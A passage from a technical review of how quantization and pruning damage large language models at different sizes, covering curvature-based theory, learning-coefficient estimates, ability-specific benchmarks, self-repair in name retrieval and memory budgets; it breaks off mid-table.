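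The limit also depends on the amount of training text. When Finzi and colleagues approximated the loss with a standard scaling law, the term for model size cancelled, leaving a limit that grows as D^0.63, where D is the number of training tokens. A model ten times larger trained on the same text therefore has one-tenth the limit per weight. If the training text also grows tenfold, the limit per weight still falls by more than half, yet the formulas fitted by Kumar and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues predict more damage from quantization in this case. The limit and the formulas can both be right, because the information argument shows only that a short description of the model exists, and rounding the weights may not produce it.

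Direct measurements add to the disagreement. When Finzi and colleagues quantized their checkpoints to 4 bits with GPTQ, loss increased less in larger models at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, though they describe the effect as not very pronounced. They left out the 12B model because it failed to quantize properly, which removed the strongest evidence against the trend. Its checkpoint was the only one from the end of training, and they suggest the drop in learning rate may have caused the failure, in line with Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' findings.

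### The curvature account

A more precise explanation starts from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Let w be those weights and δ the change that compression makes to them. Expanding the loss gives

L(w + δ) = L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The gradient g is the slope of the loss in each weight. The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Training stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one, but rounding errors are positive about as often as negative, so their gradient terms largely cancel over many weights. Dropping the gradient and the higher-order terms leaves

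ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

This is half the weight change times the curvature times the weight change. Watts and colleagues use the same expression, with the curvature taken along δ. Finzi and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which does not affect how the damage scales with size.

Take two weights, both equal to 0.5, that affect the loss independently. The loss has a curvature of 40 in one and 0.04 in the other.

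| Change to the weight | Loss increase, steep weight | Loss increase, flat weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Deleted | 5 | 0.005 |

Deleting the flat weight does one-fortieth as much damage as rounding the steep one. Magnitude pruning ranks weights only by size, so it treats these two equally.

Steep and flat directions often involve several weights at once. If the loss increase is (u + v)², where u and v are now the changes in two weights, the steep direction is to raise both equally, and the flat direction is to raise one and lower the other by the same amount. GPTQ and SparseGPT adjust the remaining weights to find such flat combinations.

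### What has to change as models grow

If the errors in different weights are independent and average zero, the expected loss increase is

ΔL ≈ ½ × N × σ² × h

where N is the number of weights, σ² the mean squared error per weight and h the average curvature per weight. A larger model has more weights to collect errors from, so it tolerates compression better only if σ² × h falls faster than 1/N.

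For example, with 1 billion weights, a typical error of 0.001 and an average curvature of 0.0001, the loss rises by 0.05 nats. With 10 billion weights and the same error and curvature, it rises by 0.5 nats. The larger model's loss would rise by less than the smaller model's only if its average curvature were below 0.00001.

*Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models* found that, for a given number format, rounding error relative to the weights is about the same at every model size. The absolute error therefore shrinks only if the weights do. Any remaining advantage of larger models must come from lower curvature in the loss.

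Methods that compensate for their errors have a different requirement. Finzi and colleagues analyse an idealised quantizer that first rotates the weights at random, to spread out extreme values, and then rounds them one at a time while correcting for earlier errors. Ignoring a slowly growing factor, its loss increase is at most proportional to

(σ²/N) × (√μ₁ + √μ₂ + … + √μ_N)²

where the μ's are the eigenvalues of H, meaning the curvatures along its perpendicular principal directions. If all of them equal h, the expression comes to N × σ² × h, so this quantizer has no advantage in scaling over plain rounding. If 1% of the directions carry all of the curvature, and the total stays the same, the bound is 100 times lower. A better method can therefore exploit unevenness in the curvature that plain rounding cannot, which may be one reason why the ranking of model sizes changes with the method.

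For this quantizer, the number of bits needed at a fixed loss increase falls with model size if the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues grows more slowly than √N. Finzi and colleagues argue that this condition holds, but the evidence they show is a rapidly decaying spectrum in one 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They infer from it that the sum grows more slowly than N, which is too weak to establish the condition. If the sum grew as N^0.8, a model ten times larger would need about one more bit per weight, and if it grew as N^0.3, about 0.7 bits fewer. Measuring one model is not enough to determine the growth rate. The estimated spectrum also had some negative eigenvalues, so they had to shift it upwards before taking square roots. Computing the quantizer's corrections across a whole model is also impractical.

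The quantization study of 18 models suggested that larger models have flatter loss landscapes, and experiments with random noise give more direct evidence. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to model weights and measured scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Larger models kept nearly the same scores over a wider range of noise, after which their scores fell quickly. The performance of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model changed smoothly as noise increased.

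The flat region appears mostly in the scores. When Chen and colleagues used likelihood-based measures, the landscape stayed smooth, so a model inside the flat region may already have lost some confidence in its answers. They also searched for the most damaging direction among moves of equal length, and performance collapsed after a very short move in that direction at every model size they tested. A model that tolerates random noise may therefore not tolerate the change that a compression method makes. They suggest over-parameterisation as a likely reason for the wide flat regions, but they did not test it separately.

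### Why the quadratic formula fails past the knee

The curvature at the trained weights describes the loss only near those weights. As δ grows, the higher-order terms that the formula drops become important.

Ji and colleagues measured where the quadratic formula starts to become inaccurate in Pythia-1B. They randomly changed the weights of one attention head or feed-forward block at a time and recorded how far the model's next-token predictions shifted on a bracket-matching task. With changes of 2.5% of the typical weight, the formula was accurate to within 0.04% for the median component. In a closer study of seven components at six stages of training, the actual shift exceeded the formula's prediction by up to 9% when the changes were 15% of the typical weight, and by up to 44% when they were 40%.

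In the quantization comparison's example group of eight weights, without its large value, the typical error was about 6% of the weights' size at 4 bits and 14% at 3 bits. Errors of this size look safe in a single component, but quantization changes every component at once. When the 18-model study changed whole models, linear and quadratic approximations stopped working at an error of about 10%.

Pruning changes the weights even more. If a matrix's weights follow a bell curve, deleting the smallest half removes about 7% of their total squared size, so the norm of the error is about 27% of the norm of the original weights. That is outside the range in which the quadratic formula described whole models well, even though 50% pruning is often near the knee, where the loss starts to climb. The formula helps to choose which weight to delete next, but it is a poor basis for predicting where the knee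 is.

### From volume to bits per weight

Urdshals and colleagues derive the critical number of bits from the volume of weight settings that keep the loss low:

1. Let K(w) be the loss at nearby weights w minus the loss at the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings with K(w) ≤ ε.
2. For small ε, singular learning theory gives V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ, leaving out a slowly varying logarithm. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is a constant.
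3. A quantizer with spacing h divides the space of weights into cells of volume h^N. If the cell around the trained weights lies entirely inside the low-loss region, rounding cannot raise the loss by more than ε.
4. Checking this directly is hard, so they require only that the cell have no more volume than the region. Dropping the constant, h^N ≤ ε^λ.
5. The widest allowed spacing is therefore h = ε^(λ/N).
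6. The number of levels per weight is proportional to 1/h, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits:

b ≈ (λ/N) × log₂(1/ε)

If the loss increase for a single weight w is w², it stays within ε over an interval of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. With N such independent weights, λ is N/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A weight whose loss increase is w⁴ adds ¼, and a pair of weights that affects the loss only through its sum adds ½ in total instead of 1. In this account, spare capacity is the amount by which λ falls short of N/2.

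| Local learning coefficient | Bits at ε = 2⁻⁴ (0.063 nats) | Bits at ε = 2⁻⁸ (0.004 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| N/2 | 2 | 4 |
| N/4 | 1 | 2 |
| N/8 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the bottom-right entry, log₂(1/ε) is 8, and an eighth of 8 is 1.

Size helps only if λ grows more slowly than N. If λ doubles whenever N doubles, the critical number of bits stays the same, however many spare weights the larger model has. If λ grows as N^0.8, a tenfold increase in N cuts that number by 37%, from 4 bits to about 2.5.

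However, this volume may not match the shape of a quantizer's cells. In the example with curvatures of 40 and 0.04, the settings within 0.01 nats form an ellipse that extends 0.022 either way in the steep weight and 0.71 in the flat one. A square cell with the same area has sides of 0.22, so rounding can move the steep weight by up to 0.11. That would raise the loss by 0.25 nats, 25 times the tolerance. Using the full volume would require finer spacing in steep directions and coarser spacing in flat ones. The formula therefore describes what a well-designed code could aim for more than what a quantizer with the same spacing everywhere would achieve.

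The derivation is also for very small tolerances, whereas the Pythia experiments used 0.5 nats. At that tolerance, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. The smallest workable setting of Urdshals and colleagues' quantizer, n_q = 4, takes 2 bits per weight. The constants left out of the derivation matter more here than the log₂(1/ε) term.

### The Pythia test

Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable. They plotted the critical n_q, the fewest levels that stayed within their 0.5-nat tolerance, against the estimated λ. Straight lines fitted to the selected checkpoints had an R² of about 0.98 or higher for the models shown. The fits exclude some checkpoints of the same models that did not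 follow the line.

This is good evidence that λ and n_q rise together during training, but it does not confirm the formula's shape. The formula makes the number of bits proportional to λ, so n_q, the number of levels, should grow exponentially with λ. If λ doubles from a point where n_q is 16, the formula gives an increase from 4 bits to 8, or 256 levels, whereas a straight line through zero gives 32 levels. Over a short range of λ, the exponential and the line are hard to tell apart.

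The fits provide less evidence about model size. N is constant within one model's training run, so the data cannot show how λ/N changes with N. Each model could have an excellent fit whether λ/N rose, fell or stayed level from one size to the next. λ and the critical n_q also both rise with the training step, as do the number of tokens seen and, for much of the run, the effects of a falling learning rate. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the critical n_q against the training step gives curves much like those against λ.

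Ji and colleagues' work on Pythia-1B shows how much a shared trend can contribute to such a correlation. They compared the total curvature of each component with the damage from removing it across 154 checkpoints, and found a median rank correlation of 0.59. It fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints still correlated at 0.51 after the same adjustment, so the trend did not explain the whole relationship. A similar analysis of λ and the critical n_q would make the Pythia result more informative.

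### What the estimates of the coefficient measure

Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues estimated it by drawing random weight settings near the trained ones, with a preference for low loss, and averaging the loss increase:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at the trained weights)

Here nβ sets how strongly the draws favour low loss. A second setting, γ, sets how strongly they stay near the trained weights. For a purely quadratic loss with curvatures μ, Ji and colleagues give the result as

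λ̂ = ½ × Σ nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

summed over all directions. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With those values and no other adjustments, the direction with curvature 40 adds 0.40 to the estimate and the one with curvature 0.04 adds only 0.002, although each adds ½ to the true coefficient. The estimate is therefore a soft count of directions steeper than a threshold, which the researcher's settings determine. That may be more relevant to practical compression than the true λ, since very flat directions can absorb a lot of rounding, but it is a different quantity.

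The estimates have several other problems:

- They came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. Putting 300 into the formula for the 6.9B model at a tolerance of 2⁻⁸ gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight.
- The sampler's step size was more than 300 times as large for the 14-million-parameter model as for the 6.9B, and models from 1B upwards had 100 steps per chain instead of 200. Ji and colleagues show that short chains give results that depend on both settings, so estimates for different sizes are not on a common scale. Urdshals and colleagues accordingly concentrate on comparisons within one model.
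- In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling moved weights by several times their own typical size, far outside the region where predictions stayed the same. Holding the draws close enough to avoid this left an estimate that reflected mainly the restriction and hardly the loss.

Theory gives the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, so researchers can use these networks to check the estimators. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that some sampling chains became unstable even on these networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested networks of up to about 100 million parameters and found that samplers with adaptive step sizes did best, which supports Urdshals and colleagues' choice of that type of sampler. A transformer's loss is much less regular, so an estimator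 that is accurate on linear networks may still be inaccurate on transformers.

The theory behind the volume law also assumes that training examples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues justify this assumption for pretraining by counting each context window of text as one example. They do not extend the argument to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it does not yet cover the instruction-trained models that people usually compress.

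### Pruning and low-rank factorisation

The volume argument is about small errors spread over all the weights, so it fits quantization well. Deleting weights or reducing the rank of weight matrices moves the model to a particular distant point, and knowing the size of the low-loss region is not enough to tell whether it contains that point.

The appendix results reflect this difference. With low-rank factorisation, the critical size of the compressed model mostly rose with the estimated λ, so models with higher estimates could lose fewer parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the critical size levelled off late in training while λ kept rising. The head-pruning curves were too irregular to compare with λ. The Pythia study is therefore fairly strong evidence of a link between λ and compressibility within a training run for quantization, weaker evidence for factorisation and no evidence for pruning.

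Ji and colleagues' results are also mixed for the removal of whole components. In the finished Pythia-1B, they estimated λ separately for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Removing components with higher estimates tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64 on the artificial bracket task but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The eight heads in the first layer also compensated for one another, so removing all of them did far more harm than the separate removals suggested. Changes in their summed curvature correlated with changes in the summed damage from single removals (0.71) but not with changes in the damage from removing all eight (0.03). Pruning usually removes many parts together, so local measurements of single parts can badly overstate how much capacity is spare.

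### Measuring flatness across sizes

Someone testing the curvature account does not need to compute the Hessian or estimate λ. It is enough to add random noise to each weight, equal on average to a fraction r of the typical weight in its matrix, and measure the loss increase. In the quadratic range,

ΔL ≈ A × r²

where A measures the model's total curvature in units of its own weights. Ji and colleagues' procedure suggests two refinements. Averaging the results for a noise pattern and its exact opposite cancels the gradient term, and repeating the test with half the noise should give a quarter of the loss increase. If it gives much less than a quarter, the larger noise was already past the quadratic range.

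If A is 8, for instance, noise of 5% raises the loss by 0.02 nats. Because a given number format has about the same relative error at every model size, A should roughly predict the damage from mild plain rounding. If A falls as size increases within a family of models trained with the same recipe and number of tokens, the larger models are flatter. If A stays level but GPTQ does less damage to the larger models, their advantage must come from GPTQ being better able to steer its errors into flat directions in those models.

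## Checking what perplexity does not show

Nearly every inflection point so far comes from the loss on ordinary text, averaged over tokens. That average can stay almost unchanged when a compressed model loses an ability that few tokens depend on. Tests of particular abilities often show damage earlier than the loss does, and they sometimes rank model sizes in a different order.

### How a rare failure disappears in an average

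Suppose compression raises a model's loss by 2 nats on 1% of the tokens in a test text and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats, which takes a perplexity of 8.00 to 8.16. With a tolerance of 0.10 nats, the model is still far from its inflection point. On the affected tokens, though, the probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of e², or 7.4. A correct token that had a probability of 0.90 now has a probability of 0.12, and the model will probably write something else.

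If an ability matters for a share f of the tokens, a tolerance of ε in average loss allows the loss on those tokens to rise by ε/f when the loss on other tokens stays the same. With a tolerance of 0.10 nats, the loss on tokens that make up 1% of the text can rise by 10 nats each. Small gains elsewhere can also hide the damage. A rise of 2 nats on 1% of tokens would leave the average unchanged if the other 99% improved by about 0.02 nats each. Pruning has produced gains of about that size, slightly lowering OPT-175B's loss.

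Long answers add another problem, because one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, and compression lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 98%. That raises the loss by only 0.01 nats per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of a flawless solution falls from 61% to 36%.

A tester who has run both models on the same text can look for rare failures without further runs by keeping the difference in loss for each token. In the first example, 1% of tokens would show a rise of more than 1 nat, which is much more alarming than a mean rise of 0.02. Grouping tokens into names, numbers and code can then show where the damage is. But this method finds failures only in abilities that the text requires, and Wikipedia articles contain little multi-step arithmetic.

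Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. If a compressed model gets 10 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 10 right that it used to get wrong, its score stays the same. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that found such changes even when accuracy scores were similar, so it helps to count changed answers as well as correct ones.

### Stored facts in the Vicuna models

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, compared perplexity with performance on practical tasks in Vicuna, a family of chatbots made by fine-tuning LLaMA. They compressed the models with magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, without retraining. Under Wanda and SparseGPT, the two better pruning methods, perplexity did not change significantly until 45–60% of the weights were removed. For each task, they then looked for the most they could prune a model before its performance fell more than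 5% below the original's.

| Task | Pruning tolerated |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions from memory | 20–25% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 20–40% |
| Answering factual questions with documents supplied | about 40% (7B), about 50% (13B) |
| Open-ended conversation, graded by GPT-4 | about 25% |

Factual recall failed badly once pruning reached about 30–35%. The contrast between the first and third rows suggests that pruning damaged the facts stored in the weights more than the ability to find an answer in a supplied text. Summaries of news articles also held up well, though less so for long articles. With documents supplied, the 13B model also tolerated more quantization than the 7B, staying within the limit at 4 bits while the 7B needed 8.

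The gap between perplexity and factual recall is probably smaller than it looks. Pruning LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda had already raised its loss by about 0.25 nats, so a tester with a tolerance of 0.10 nats would have put the inflection point well before 45–60%. Jaiswal and colleagues report that 8-bit quantization lowered performance on factual questions by 8–10%. This is a surprisingly large drop for such mild compression, and I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

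### Which abilities fall first in newer models

*UniComp* repeats the exercise on newer models and more than 40 datasets. Its main models are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Besides distillation, it covers Wanda and SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant with weights and activations at 8 bits. It divides each compressed model's score by the original model's and averages the ratios for each ability:

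| Model and method | Knowledge | Other languages and social bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 84% | 68% | 40% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 86% | 74% | 48% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 100% | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 100% | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 90% | 93% | 79% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 93% | 94% | 76% | 69% |
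| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 99% | 96% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Reasoning usually suffers most and knowledge least. The scores in the instruction-following column come from 300 prompts, so ten-point differences there could easily be noise. Another benchmark, *ACE-Compression* (2026), also finds that pruning harms models' ability to pick truthful answers more than quantization does.

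This seems to contradict Jaiswal and colleagues, who found that compression damaged factual knowledge early. But the knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple choice, and recognising a fact among four options is easier than producing it. Guessing also inflates the share of the score that a model appears to retain. After Wanda pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score falls from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it appears to retain 66%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores reduces this to 43%. The same correction lowers the overall figure for knowledge from 84% to about 72%, and for reasoning from 40% to about 17%. Reasoning falls further because the pruned model does no better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Guessing therefore does not explain the gap between knowledge and reasoning.

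*UniComp* reports that Llama-3.1-8B kept only 10–21% of its reasoning performance after pruning removed 9.6% of its weights, all from one part of the network. This result needs caution because the model did far better after losing half its weights throughout the network, so the two experiments probably differ in some way besides the pruning.

Safety scores had almost no correlation (−0.04) with retained performance across 17 combinations of model and compression method. With GPTQ, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B kept all of its knowledge score, but its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) fell from 87 to 37. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak responses, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

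### Reasoning by model size

*UniComp* also tests reasoning models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The DeepSeek models below are Llama models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The loss increases are calculated from the WikiText-2 perplexities.

| Model | Loss increase, half pruned (nats) | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, half pruned | GSM8K, 4 bits |
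|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.31 | 41.3% | 2.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.13 | 69.0% | 17.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.07 | 84.5% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 | 88.0% | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.12 | 89.3% | 78.4% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.13 | 71.0% | 49.1% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 0.34 | 93.0% | 88.4% | 92.5% |

The pruning method is SparseGPT and the 4-bit method is GPTQ. From 1.7B to 14B, the Qwen3 models show no steady trend in loss, but the share of their GSM8K score that they keep after pruning rises from 26% to 88%. The perplexities come from the base versions, and the GSM8K scores probably come from the versions trained to reason, so the columns may be for different weights.

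The DeepSeek models avoid that problem, and the conflict between loss and maths scores is even sharper for them. Pruning raises the 70B model's loss more than twice as much as the 8B model's, yet the 70B's GSM8K score falls by 4.6 points and the 8B's by 22. The smaller model is therefore more tolerant as measured by loss, but less tolerant as measured by GSM8K. Part of the larger model's advantage on GSM8K comes from its higher starting score. The number of wrong answers grew by nearly the same factor in both models, 1.8 in the 8B and 1.6 in the 70B.

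The table omits Qwen3-32B, whose results look faulty. Its original score is 71.7%, below the 4B model's, and it falls to 0.8% under SparseGPT but rises to 72.6% under Wanda.

At 4 bits, models with 4B or more parameters lost little. The two smallest models lost more under GPTQ, though the 1.7B model lost only about one point under AWQ. The size comparison didn't include lower bit widths, so it doesn't show where the inflection point for reasoning lies in the larger models. Cheng and colleagues fitted separate curves for mathematics, code and question answering, which is another reason to measure that point for each ability.

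### Uncertainty across twelve models

A compressed model can also keep choosing the right answer while becoming less certain of it. The benchmark *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (June 2026) measures this in twelve models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Falcon families. It uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers large enough to include the correct one about 90% of the time. A less certain model needs larger sets.

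The benchmark has five multiple-choice tasks, each with 2,000 questions and six options per question. Two of the options are "I don't know" and "None of the above". For each model, the procedure is:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to each option.
2. On half of the questions, find the threshold that the correct option's probability reaches 90% of the time.
3. On the other half, put every option that reaches the threshold into the answer set.
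4. Check that about 90% of the sets contain the correct option, then report their average size.

Suppose the threshold is 0.08 and a model gives the six options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Three options are above the threshold, so the set contains those three. After compression, the threshold is 0.05 and the probabilities are 0.35, 0.25, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04. The set now contains five options, although the model's first choice and its accuracy on this question have not changed. The benchmark averages the results with those of a second rule, which adds options from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a threshold.

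The table gives set sizes averaged over the five tasks. QuaRot applies a rotation that spreads out the outliers, then stores both weights and activations in 4 bits.

| Model | Original set size | Wanda, 50% | AWQ, 4-bit weights | QuaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.09 | +0.49 | +0.10 | +2.56 |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.60 | +0.37 | +0.20 | +0.72 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.17 | +0.25 | +0.01 | +0.37 |
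| Llama-3.2 1B | 3.57 | +0.08 | +0.19 | +1.94 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.45 | +0.49 | +0.08 | +0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.92 | +0.37 | +0.22 | not tested |

According to the benchmark, larger models tolerate compression better, and the Llama-2 results under Wanda and QuaRot clearly support this. The small increase in set size for the 1B model under Wanda does not show tolerance, because its sets already averaged almost 3.6 options before compression. That is about the size a model would need if it ruled out the two extra options and guessed among the other four.

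Other results go against the conclusion. With 4-bit weights, Llama-3.1 70B loses more certainty than the 8B, relative to where each started, under AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding. In Qwen3, QuaRot severely damaged the 8B, 14B and 32B models alike, leaving them with sets of 5.3 to 5.6 options and accuracy of 16–21%. The size of the uncompressed Qwen3-32B's sets on general-knowledge questions is also not a fair baseline, because those sets contain the correct answer only 65% of the time instead of 90%.

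The benchmark also describes the rise in uncertainty as threshold-like. These are the set sizes as Wanda removes more weights from the two Llama-3.1 models:

| Share removed | Reading, 8B | Reading, 70B | Common sense, 8B | Common sense, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.89 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 1.89 |
| 10% | 1.91 | 1.64 | 2.76 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 1.94 | 1.64 | 2.75 | 2.04 |
| 30% | 2.01 | 1.72 | 2.63 | 2.21 |
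| 40% | 2.06 | 1.66 | 3.04 | 2.66 |
| 50% | 2.53 | 1.56 | 3.42 | 3.16 |

In the reading task, the 8B model stays nearly flat up to 40% removed and then jumps, while the 70B hardly changes. On common-sense questions, the 70B climbs gradually from 20% onwards. With a tolerance of 0.3 extra options, the 70B reaches the limit at about 29% removed and the 8B at about 42%. The larger model has the earlier inflection point on this task, even though it does better on average. Some of these curves look threshold-like, but steps of 10 points are too coarse to tell a sudden jump from a steep climb.

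Average set size can hide differences between groups. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that a system can meet a 90% target overall while failing on a rare subgroup, so a tester should check important groups separately.

### Repair after damage to name retrieval

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) presents the strongest evidence against the claim about size. In its name-retrieval task, a prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, then describes John giving someone a drink and stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The researchers scored each model by its logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before scores are converted to probabilities, and each extra logit of difference multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7.

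Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, look back at the correct name and raise its logit. Gupta and colleagues disabled some of these heads and measured three quantities:

- The removed contribution, D, is what the disabled heads had been adding directly to the score.
- Self-repair is the change in the rest of the network that offsets this loss.
- The remaining harm, H, is the fall in the final score.

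The three are related by

H = D − (R + B + N)

where the terms in brackets make up the repair. R comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name that the model is about to repeat. When the retrieval heads go, these heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less. B is the net change in all the other heads and feed-forward blocks. N is a usually small correction for the final normalisation step.

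Disabling the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Copy suppression contributed 0.32 of this, and the other parts contributed 0.51.

The comparison across sizes used six Pythia models, with the removed contribution held at 0.5 logits by interpolating between measurements. The 410M model repaired about 0.55 logits, so its score ended slightly higher than before the damage. The 12B model repaired only about 0.12 logits, leaving its score about 0.38 lower than before.

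They repeated the test with about 0.8 logits removed, on 2,000 new prompts:

| Pythia size | Removed contribution | Remaining harm | Harm as a share of the removed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

Most of the change comes between 1.4B and 2.8B. The three smaller models repair everything, but copy suppression provides most of the repair at 410M and almost none at 1B and 1.4B, where other attention heads provide it instead. One reason for the difference at 12B is that its copy-suppression heads normally subtract only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 at 410M, so reducing that subtraction can restore much less.

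The larger models still respond to damage. When Gupta and colleagues prevented selected backup heads from adjusting, harm in the 12B model rose by another 0.30 logits. Since the net attention response was only 0.07, some heads may have counteracted others, but the experiment did not test this.

### Checks with OPT, quantization and head pruning

When 0.5 logits were removed in OPT models, the part that copy suppression did not restore grew with model size across four models from 125M to 6.7B parameters. This supports one half of the explanation, but the measurement leaves out the other forms of repair.

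Gupta and colleagues then stored the retrieval heads' weights in 4 bits instead of disabling the heads. To make the damage comparable across models, they quantized enough heads to remove about 0.5 logits of the heads' contribution, though Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B fell short even with 40 and 170 heads quantized, respectively. The share of the removed contribution that remained as harm rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between, and from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B.

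A separate sweep on Pythia-410M used a deliberately poor quantization grid, with its range stretched threefold on one side. Ten quantized heads lost 1.70 logits, but the final score fell by only 0.54. This shows repair under heavy rounding error, but it is not evidence about the trend across sizes, which was measured with a properly fitted grid.

The head-pruning test disabled half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model. Up to 200,000 random choices of heads were searched for the three that disabled the most important retrieval heads. With these three choices, repair stayed positive but was smaller in larger models. With ordinary random choices, repair varied around zero and showed no steady trend with size. Real pruning methods try to keep important heads, so the three selected choices are a poor guide to how those methods would affect repair.

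The trend is fairly convincing for this task and this kind of damage, since it appears in two families and under both disabling and quantization. Extending it further is harder:

- The prompts all come from 30 templates for one task.
- The damage targets heads chosen for their importance and spares the copy-suppression heads.
- The largest model has 12 billion parameters.
- There is one trained model per size, and the larger Pythia models had fewer tokens per parameter.

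The harm is also modest in practice. The intact 12B model gives the right name a lead of 4.32 logits, or odds of about 75 to 1. Losing 0.38 logits reduces the odds to about 51 to 1, so the model would still normally write "Mary".

### Why larger models can repair less and still have flatter curves

Gupta and colleagues matched models by how much their retrieval heads were damaged, rather than by how much the models were compressed. The harm to an ability equals the contribution that compression removes multiplied by the share of it that the network fails to repair. A larger model can therefore repair a smaller share and still lose less, if compression removes less of the contribution in the first place.

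If some amount of compression removes 2.0 logits in the small model and 0.8 in the large one, the shares from the Pythia quantization test, 55% and 91%, give a remaining harm of 1.10 logits in the small model and 0.73 in the large. With those shares, the large model does worse only if its removed contribution is more than about 60% of the small model's. Nobody has measured that ratio for ordinary compression of the whole network. The noise experiments suggest that many larger models have flatter loss around the weights, which would tend to keep the ratio low.

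Even if the large model did worse at retrieving names, its perplexity might not show it. At average odds of 75 to 1, losing 0.38 logits adds only about 0.006 nats to the loss on the name, counting just the two names as candidates. The loss would rise more in sentences where the margin was already small, by up to 0.38 nats. If such names made up 0.5% of a text, they would add less than 0.002 nats to its average loss. A slightly smaller loss increase on the other 99.5% of tokens would more than offset that.

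Gupta and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so this explanation is untested. A direct test would be to compress whole models from one family with an ordinary method and record the removed contribution, the remaining harm and the loss on general text at each compression level. If the larger models had flatter loss curves but greater harm on name retrieval, they would be more tolerant of compression as measured by loss but less tolerant as measured by name retrieval.

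## Choosing between a compressed large model and a smaller one

A fixed amount of memory can hold a large model stored in few bits per weight or a smaller one stored in more. The right choice is the model that performs better after compression, even if compression degraded it more.

### What fits in 18 GB

On weights alone, a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bits (17.5 GB), a 32B model at 4 bits (16 GB) and an 8B model at 16 bits (16 GB) all fit in 18 GB. A running model also needs memory for the scales of its quantized weights and for the key-value cache, which holds the attention keys and values of every token so far. With 16-bit values, the cache takes this many bytes per token:

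2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × 2

For Llama 3 70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 330,000 bytes. The table assumes a text of 4,096 tokens and one 16-bit scale per 128 weights. The cache sizes in the other three rows are based on the designs of the Qwen3 models.

| Candidate | Weights | Scales | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B at 2 bits | 17.5 GB | 1.1 GB | 1.3 GB | 19.9 GB |
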